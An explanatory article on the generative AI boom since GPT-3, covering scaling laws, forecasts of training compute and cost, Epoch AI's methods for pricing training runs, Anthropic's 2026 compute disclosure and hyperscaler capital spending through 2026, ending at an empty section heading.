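# The generative AI boom since GPT-3, Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT

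## 2020 to 2022: GPT-3 and the forecasts made before ChatGPT

The generative AI boom is the surge in investment, large training runs, data-centre construction and everyday use of AI that began in the early 2020s. Its start is usually dated to one of three events. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could take on new tasks from a few written examples. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI publicly released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3.

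A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other material after training on many examples. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its output fits the examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Because the totals are so large, researchers often count in petaFLOPS-days instead, one of which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. A quantity with a doubling time of T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, so a doubling time of 6 months means 4× a year. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment.

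### What GPT-3 showed

Before GPT-3, engineers usually adapted a language model to a particular job by fine-tuning it. They collected thousands of labelled examples of the job, adjusted the model's parameters on them, and repeated the process for the next job. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the parameters fixed and put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76% right with no examples and 86% with several, against a previous best of 68%. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, it got 71% right with examples, against 60.5% for the best model fine-tuned to answer from memory. It scored lower than a fine-tuned model on another question set, Natural Questions (30% against 37%), and did badly at judging whether one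 sentence follows from another. But one training run could now serve many uses, so a company could justify spending more on it.

For GPT-3, OpenAI kept nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, its 2019 model, but increased the number of parameters from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a workshop on GPT-3, notes that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

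Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the total is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the same total as 3,640 petaFLOPS-days. A standard laptop would need several millennia to do that much computation. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was a plausible cost. When Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, they ruled out a second run as too expensive.

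The case for spending more rested on the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token of unfamiliar text. With enough data, the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant.

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. For training compute, optimally used, the exponent is 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. These gains are small for the added resources, but they were predictable, since the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. A developer could fit the curve on small runs and estimate in advance what loss a run a hundred times larger would reach. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute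 should make the model about five times larger and use not quite twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice.

GPT-3 was a test of the scaling curve as well as a product. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the loss departed only slightly from the power law over two more orders of magnitude of compute. Scores on most tasks also rose with size, and examples in the prompt often helped larger models more. These results made the next large run look like less of a gamble, because developers could estimate its loss in advance. But nobody could predict from the curve which abilities would appear at a given loss or what customers would pay for them. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the trend must flatten eventually, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment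 of deep learning, classes such laws as local empirical models rather than universal theorems.

### The argument that growth had to stop

Under a power law with a small exponent, steady progress needs exponentially growing compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in 2018, two years before GPT-3, measured that growth across well-known results from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The analysts counted operations directly where a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Training compute had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5× a year. Before 2012 it had doubled around every two years.

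OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually stop the trend, but noted that the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. The company wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would not continue in the short term. Carey (2018) replied within weeks, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, that experiments could not keep growing that fast for long.

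Lohn and Musser made the fullest version of that argument in January 2022. They priced compute at Google's cloud rate, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, and initially assumed that this price would stay constant and that buyers could get as many chips as they would pay for. They also assumed that the chips ran at full speed all the time, which lowers the estimated cost and so favours continued growth. The 3.4-month trend implied a model of just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. In May 2023 the projected cost passes $13 billion, the cost of the search for the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it passes US GDP. By then, nearly sixteen doublings in four and a half years have raised it from $450 million to about $27 trillion.

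Cheaper chips would delay the crossing only slightly, because halving the price of compute pays for just one more doubling, which lasts 3.4 months on this trend. If price-performance, the computing power that a dollar spent on chips buys, doubled every four years, the crossing would move to November 2026; if it doubled every two years, it would move to May 2027. Lohn and Musser then dropped the assumption of unlimited chips. They assumed that data centres received 35 million accelerators a year, probably an overestimate, and found that by the end of 2025 a single model would occupy all of them for three years. A third obstacle was traffic between processors, because the largest models no longer fitted on one chip and some experts doubted that developers could split the work much further.

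They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken. They argued that progress would have to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and that governments should prioritise talent over outspending rivals on compute.

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling in training compute had to end. Their own figures showed signs of a slowdown, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the 20,000 petaFLOPS-days that the trend implied for its release date. But the end of that rate mattered much less than their brief suggests, because the training compute of the largest models went on growing by about 5× a year. Suppose a run costs $4.6 million in mid-2020 and compute then grows 4× a year at constant prices. By mid-2026 the bill is about $19 billion, which is enormous but far below the GDP of the United States. Lohn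 and Musser had themselves estimated that a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million, and they did not regard that as out of reach. Their proof that the doubling had to end was sound, but it was weak evidence that spending on compute would soon become less important.

### Projections of compute and spending

The research institute Epoch AI projected slower exponential growth in training compute the same year. Using more than a hundred milestone models going back to 1952, it found that compute had doubled about every 6 months since the start of deep learning, compared with roughly every 20 months before. It then simulated how long the fast trend could last before growth fell back to the older pace. It gave a 75% weight to a slowdown after about 8 more years, 20% to one after 12 years, and 5% to one after 18 years.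 For 2025, the median projection for the largest run was 10^25.90 FLOP, about 250 times GPT-3, with a range from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. Epoch AI described these numbers as naive projections of past trends, not predictions. The projections did well, as measured growth since then has been about 5× a year, slightly above the 4× they assumed.

Training costs in dollars were harder to forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* came out in January 2023 but uses data only up to July 2022, so it belongs with the forecasts made before ChatGPT. It divides a model's training compute by the compute that a dollar of hardware delivers over an assumed two-year working life, running at 35% of its top speed. The result is an amortised training cost, meaning the share of the hardware's value that one run uses up, excluding energy. This cost had grown about 3× a year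 across 124 systems, but only about 1.6× a year among the largest. The best guess for the most expensive run in 2025 was $380 million, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. That interval is a weak test of the forecast because almost any plausible outcome falls inside it. The bolder prediction was that costs would grow only about 1.6× a year after 2025, though the author admitted that this rate rested partly on intuition.

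In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a report on "biological anchors" that estimated when someone could afford the compute to train an AI system that would transform the economy. The estimate required a forecast of spending on training runs. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected the most expensive run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to then double about every two years until 2040 and level off at 1% of GDP. Her conservative figure for 2025 was $300 million. She based her forecast on what companies could afford if the spending could produce a transformative model, and she included unreleased models, which she expected to be two to eight times more expensive than published ones.

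Cotra's forecast had spending on training rise too early. It projected an $80 million training run by the end of 2021, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost tens of millions of dollars. In 2022 Cotra lowered her odds of a billion-dollar run by 2025. In 2023 she again called it probable, when Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run so far was still under $100 million.

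### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI and other global risks. They argued in teams and revised their forecasts until the organisers froze them on 31 October, 30 days before ChatGPT's release.

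One question was how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives a median of $35 million for the superforecasters and $60 million for the experts. The superforecasters' figure was already too low when the forecasts were frozen, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 at a higher estimated cost. The experts' figure equals Epoch AI's figure for the largest reasonable run of 2023, so they were about a year behind. The longer forecasts look worse. For 2030, both groups expected only about $100 million to $180 million. Between 2024 and 2050, the superforecasters' answers implied that spending would grow 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' answers implied 6% to 20%. The big cloud companies' capex grew far faster than that in 2025 and 2026.

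The teams also wrote down their reasons. Many forecasters applied a modest multiplier to the cost of current projects. One team observed that training costs had stayed around $10 million for some years, and another that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, when OpenAI's old trend implied hundreds of millions. Some expected Meta and Google to cut spending. Others cited that year's Chinchilla paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which found that developers had overrated parameters and underrated data, so text might run short. A few wondered whether the spending spree had been "just researchers showing off". Most of this was a fair description of mid-2022. Hadshar records much less discussion of the possibility that a successful product might pay for the next training run, though one team did argue that new revenue would bring in more money.

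The tournament asked about the price of computing, but not directly about the FLOP of the largest training run. The superforecasters' median for 2024 works out to 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. According to Hadshar, Epoch AI's estimate of the actual figure was outside the superforecasters' 90% range by 2023. Part of the gap is due to definitions, because the question specified retail prices and large buyers pay less.

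The results on capability came in 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. MATH contains problems from school mathematics contests, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages.

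| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The averages are 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology does not explain these averages. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

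An earlier contest suggests that the low spending forecasts and the low benchmark forecasts were separate mistakes. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for June 2022, and a 2023 post by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence compared them with the results. On MMLU the superforecasters expected 57%, and the best model scored 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model, Google's Minerva, scored 50%. Epoch AI estimated that Minerva's training compute cost $3.27 million, less than the usual estimate for GPT-3, so the forecasters could have got MATH right without foreseeing a spending boom if they had better judged what a model trained on an existing budget could do.

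Forecasts about money have also erred in both directions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated compute and economic indicators. Anyone who extended OpenAI's 3.4-month trend also overestimated compute. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated spending. But on language and mathematics, the forecasts from 2021 and 2022 that missed were all too low. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in mid-2022 likewise expected it to take years to develop a model that could write an essay for a high-school history class, and it took months. This bias could be corrected, though. Steinhardt, who had been more pessimistic about MATH than the superforecasters in 2021, forecast again in mid-2022 for July 2023. Planned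 Obsolescence reports that the result on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the result on MMLU at the 66th.

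## August 2022 to 2024: Stable Diffusion, ChatGPT and the cost of training

In early 2022 people could use the best-known image generators, such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, only through the companies' services. On 22 August 2022 Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights, the model's trained parameters, so anyone with a good gaming graphics card could run the model at home, alter it or build a product on it. Researchers in Munich and at the start-up Runway had developed the method, and Stability AI supplied the computing power. Training took about 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, put the cost at about $600,000, roughly an eighth of what Lohn and Musser thought plausible for GPT-3. In October investors put $101 million into Stability AI. The company then struggled to earn money from a model that others could run for free, and Mostaque resigned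 in March 2024.

ChatGPT reached far more people. Developers could already pay to use similar models from OpenAI, but ChatGPT was available on a free web page. OpenAI had also trained it further on human ratings so that it followed instructions in a conversation. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release.

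That month Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, announced that it would invest several billion dollars more. The press reported the amount as $10 billion. Microsoft remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, as it had been since 2019, so OpenAI would spend part of the money on Microsoft's computing services.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind the first ChatGPT had scored around the bottom tenth. OpenAI had disclosed GPT-3's size and training data in 2020, but it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

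Companies needed chips to train or run such models, and most bought them from Nvidia. In May 2023 Nvidia forecast sales of $11 billion for the quarter to July, about 50% more than analysts expected, and its market value briefly passed $1 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, led by Nvidia's new H100 chip. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5× a year.

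### How Epoch AI prices a training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so outsiders have to estimate it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study for Epoch AI and Stanford University, presents the most detailed method. Epoch AI's earlier estimates spread the price of the hardware over an assumed life of two years. The 2024 study instead estimates what the chips are worth when training starts and counts the value they lose during the run as part of its cost.

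The calculation starts with the acquisition cost, the full price of buying the hardware. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. Each server holds eight of these chips, and its processors, memory and internal wiring raise the cost per chip by a factor of 1.66. Networking between servers accounts for 19% of a cluster's cost, which raises the cost per chip by a further factor of 1.23, to about $30,600.

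Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money. Price-performance had improved by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 10^0.14, or 1.38. The value of a chip t years after it became available is therefore

value at start = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × t).

After one year 72% of the value is left. The amortised cost of the run, before energy, is then approximately

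value at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10.

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, and there are 8,760 hours in a year. The last two terms multiply to 0.32, so using a chip for a year costs 32% of its value at the start. The exact exponential formula gives 28%, but the difference is small for runs of a few months. Cottier and colleagues chose the approximation because outsiders who don't know the number of chips or the length of the run can often still estimate chip-hours by dividing the training compute by the speed each chip achieved.

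Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of energy last. They multiply the chip-hours by the power each chip draws, assuming that Nvidia chips draw 75% of their rated power on average. They add 10% for cooling and power distribution in the data centres of the largest cloud companies, or 25% elsewhere, and then apply the average industrial price of electricity.

Cottier and colleagues put the acquisition cost of GPT-4's training hardware at $800 million. That would buy about 26,000 A100s, the chip OpenAI reportedly used, at $30,600 each. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If training started that May, about 1.75 years after the first buyers received their A100s, the cluster would have kept 57% of its value, or about $455 million, and would be losing $147 million a year. Over three months it would lose $37 million, and electricity brings the total close to the published estimate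 of $40 million for the amortised cost. The acquisition cost is twenty times higher because OpenAI could go on using the chips after the run. It is the better guide to how much capital a company needs to compete, while the amortised cost is closer to the value used up in training one model.

A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud company. Cottier and colleagues use the price for a three-year commitment, since large customers negotiate discounts on the public rates. The results are still about twice as high on average as those of the amortised method, and they expect them to be too high for developers that own their chips or have private agreements. Mostaque's $600,000 for Stable Diffusion works out at $4 per chip-hour, which is a rental price. The amortised method would give about $100,000 for the same run, so comparing his figure with the $40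 million for GPT-4 would be misleading.

Very few developers have published enough to test either method. For the final training run of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, Cottier and colleagues infer a true cost of about $1.2 million, compared with their amortised estimate of $0.8 million and rental estimate of $2 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, the cost inferred from the training log is $1.98 million, compared with an amortised estimate of $0.7 million and a rental estimate of $1.5 million. The amortised estimate was too low for both models, but two models are too few to establish a bias.

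### What the method found

The main sample consists of 41 frontier models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. In this study, a frontier model is one that was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released.

| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 2.4× | 2.0× to 2.9× | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on Google's chips | 3.0× | 2.4× to 3.7× | 22 |
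| Cloud rental | 2.5× | 2.1× to 3.1× | 36 |
| Hardware acquisition | 2.5× | 2.1× to 3.0× | 40 |

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated cost of any one model. For a model trained on Nvidia chips, the 90% range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which for GPT-4's $40 million means $12 million to $160 million. An error that affects all the models equally, such as a wrong markup for servers, shifts every estimate by the same proportion and doesn't change the growth rate. Changing the depreciation rate to 0.10 or 0.18 orders of magnitude a year altered the costs by 15% at most and had no significant effect on growth. The weakest inputs are the prices of Google's TPU chips, which the company does not sell. Cottier and colleagues valued them at about $5,000 each, the geometric mean of an estimated manufacturing cost and the price of an equivalent Nvidia chip. For the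 2021 version, those two figures differ by a factor of more than five. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises the estimated growth rate to 3× a year.

On average, accelerator chips account for 44% of the amortised cost of a final training run, the rest of the server for 29%, networking for 17% and energy for 9%. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, including experiments, failed attempts and salaries. They assumed that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run. Hardware makes up 47% to 64% of this total, research staff 29% to 49% and energy 2% to 6%. The staff share depends heavily on how company stock given as pay is valued, and falls to between 19% and 33% without it. For GPT-4, hardware costs over the whole of development come to $90 million, more than twice the cost of the final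 run.

Cottier and colleagues then extended the trend. From GPT-4's release to the start of 2027 is 3.8 years, so the most expensive publicly announced model should by then cost

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion.

The low and high ends of the 90% interval for growth give $560 million and $2.3 billion, without allowing for error in the starting figure. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected the milestone sooner. In April 2024 he said that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year.

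### Compute and cost by November 2026

More recent figures from Epoch AI show faster growth. Training compute for frontier language models, defined as the five largest by compute, has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold. Training costs are rising 3.5× a year. The faster growth does not show that spending accelerated after 2023, because the older sample goes back to 2016 and includes game-playing programs and image generators.

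The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it times the compute each dollar buys. If compute grows 5× a year and cost grows 3.5×, compute per dollar must grow 5 / 3.5, or about 1.43×, a year. This is close to Epoch AI's separate finding that the performance of AI chips per dollar has improved 1.49× a year since 2023.

But they would fit almost as well if the compute estimates were wrong. In the method that Cottier and colleagues describe, chip-hours often come from estimated training compute, and the cost is then proportional to the chip-hours. If an analyst overestimates the compute of a run fourfold, the estimated cost is also four times too high, and the ratio of the two stays the same. The agreement can therefore expose a mistake in prices or arithmetic, but it is not independent proof that the runs were as large as Epoch AI believes. The periods also differ, and an average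 since 2023 need not hold for the years since 2020, because chip performance per dollar hardly changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, which gave outsiders a rare chance to test their compute estimates. Sam McCandlish, who had led the 2020 paper on scaling laws with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same statement on X and added that people usually overestimate the compute behind Claude. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, quotes McCandlish as saying that many of the models used far less than 10^26 FLOP and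 that some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier of capability.

When a company publishes nothing about a training run, outsiders estimate its compute from indirect evidence. Vladimir Nesov revised one such estimate in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. He had originally used the price Anthropic charges for its Opus 4 models, a likely profit margin and the speed of the chips that run them to estimate about 650 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. He had assumed 120 training tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training would take 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

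After Anthropic's statement, Nesov changed several assumptions. He now assumed that chips run at about 40% of their potential when serving customers, instead of 60% to 70%. This makes each parameter more expensive to run, so the same price implies a smaller model, with 450 billion active parameters. He also halved the number of tokens per parameter to 60, for a total of 27 trillion. These changes reduced his estimate to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier one. Both sets of assumptions are plausible and match the published prices, so prices alone cannot narrow the estimate of a run's compute to less than about a fourfold range.

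Anthropic gave no totals for individual models. Because the claim covers only "most" models, some may be above the threshold. Nesov thinks these may include the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. "Most" also includes the small, cheap models that Anthropic sells. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. However, the figure covers only the training of released models. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and the production of artificial training data use so much of it.

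The statement also concerns a single company. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, cites McCandlish as saying that Anthropic has no access to other developers' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic has an interest in looking efficient, but McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for stricter rules that would fall on Anthropic in particular. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold in their laws on frontier models, and Anthropic wants it lowered to 10^25, which would bring more of its models under regulation.

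Epoch AI's dashboard figures predate the disclosure by a month and do not account for it. If the recent estimates at the top of the compute ranking were four times too high for every company, compute would have grown 2,500-fold since 2020 instead of 10,000-fold, or about 4× a year instead of 5×. Cost growth would fall in proportion, from 3.5× a year to about 2.8×. This rough calculation is probably close to the worst case, because Anthropic's statement gives no reason to lower the estimates for OpenAI, Google or xAI. Even then, the largest training runs would still have grown exponentially, though the rate is less certain.

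The disclosure is stronger evidence against treating compute as a measure of ability. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and growth of 5× a year from there reaches 10^26 around the end of 2023. So some of the most capable models of 2026 used no more compute than the trend implied for the largest run more than two years earlier. They were also fairly cheap to train. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 would have cost about $200 million at GPT-4's cost per FLOP, and perhaps $60 million by early 2026 if price-performance improved 1.4× a year. Most of that year's Claude models therefore cost far less than the billion dollars that Cottier and colleagues projected. But their forecast was for the most expensive model that any developer had announced, and a larger run elsewhere could still fulfil it.

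### How much of the progress came from algorithms

Kaplan attributes the low totals to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same ability with less training compute. He considers it the dominant source of recent gains and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier of capability without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. A month earlier, Epoch AI had described AI progress as a story "dominated by scale".

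An outside estimate suggests that algorithms and compute contribute similar amounts. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models and tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If compute grows 5× a year, the combined gain is 30× a year, and algorithms account for 53% of it on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows 4× a year, their share is 56%. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, gives a guess of 60% or 80%. The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with compute growing at Epoch AI's rate, since algorithms would have to improve more than 600-fold a year. It is more plausible for a company whose training runs have grown slowly, as Anthropic's may have.

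Any such split is partly artificial, because many improvements work better in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A developer who both adopted the technique and enlarged the run could credit the gain to either change. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements needed to separate the two effects.

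Reinforcement learning complicates the accounting further. 机器之心 gives Anthropic's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining loss was practically identical, at 0.279, but their scores on the company's internal capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. The same index puts OpenAI's o3 at 149 and its GPT-4.5 at 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower pretraining loss. Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning, which is a better method but also uses additional computing power. Without totals for each stage of training, outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's improvement came from better ideas and how much came from more computing power.

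## 2025 and 2026: data-centre spending, customers and forecasts put to the test

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published its weights. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on, cost $5.6 million. Many investors concluded that AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss of any company. But DeepSeek had calculated the $5.6 million as the price of renting chips for 2.8 million chip-hours, assuming a rate of $2 an hour. The figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the cluster, so it was a poor guide to the capital a competitor would need.

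The day after R1 came out, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. S&P Global (2025) calls one of its sites, in Abilene, Texas, gigawatt-scale, meaning it will draw roughly as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The big cloud companies, or hyperscalers, did not cut their plans after R1.

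### Capital expenditure and commitments

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts the total at $416 billion, 66% more than in 2024. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the companies' January plans for 2026 with their October plans.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
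|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These plans are an imperfect measure of how much the companies are building. Amazon raised its figure by $20 billion because memory had become more expensive, so the extra money buys no extra capacity. Microsoft's figure shrank because of an accounting change, explained in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Capex includes finance leases, which resemble buying on credit, but not operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. In July Microsoft extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, which turns many of its future leases into operating leases. That removed $15 billion from its planned capex but did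 not change how much it intended to build.

Because each company defines capex differently, Epoch AI builds its own measure from SEC filings. For the same four companies and Oracle, it adds cash payments for property and equipment to the value of new finance leases. The total grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. The measure excludes operating leases, so it understates the build-out. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extended the trend to $770 billion for 2026 and noted that the companies and most analysts expected slower growth.

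Spending in the first quarter of 2026 was almost exactly on trend. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports $156.1 billion, against a projection of $155.1 billion. If that projection grows at 72% a year, the four quarters of 2026 come to about $155, $178, $203 and $233 billion, for a total of $769 billion, with $536 billion in the first three. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies actually spent $556.9 billion in those nine months, so the extrapolation was slightly too low. A matching total would be even higher, because it would include new finance leases as well as cash payments. The year would end below $770 billion only if the companies spent less than $213 billion in the fourth quarter, and four of them had already spent over $210 billion in the third.

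Analysts' forecasts were less accurate than a line drawn through past spending would have been. In November 2025, *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) forecast about $602 billion for the same five companies, which was more than a fifth too low. The Wall Street consensus rose from roughly $485 billion in January 2026 to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). Rising memory prices explain part of the analysts' error.

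The companies have also promised to spend far more in later years. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Bloomberg count of their future commitments in October 2026, including $1.3 trillion of leases that have not started, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion of other orders. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. Adding this sum to annual capex would be a mistake because chip orders become capex when the company pays for them, rent on operating leases never becomes capex, and some of the contracts are for things like media content.

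### Chips and data centres

Epoch AI also counts the chips that makers sell each quarter, and from these counts it calculates that new capacity has grown 2.5× a year since the surge of 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Dividing that 2.5× by the 1.49× yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives the growth in spending on chips:

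2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7×,

or 70% a year, which is very close to the growth in capex. The chip figures come from sales and estimated prices and the capex figures from company filings, so the match is a useful check on both. But capex covers much more than chips. Alphabet spent about 40% of its technical investment in the second quarter of 2026 on data centres and networking equipment, and about a third of Microsoft's capex went on long-lived assets. The two growth rates therefore agree only if chips have kept a roughly constant share of capex. Nor do these five companies buy all the chips, though Epoch AI estimates that their share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

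Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of that. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3× a year, while the record for power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3× a year. The difference comes mostly from chips that do more computation per watt. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

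### From cash flow to debt

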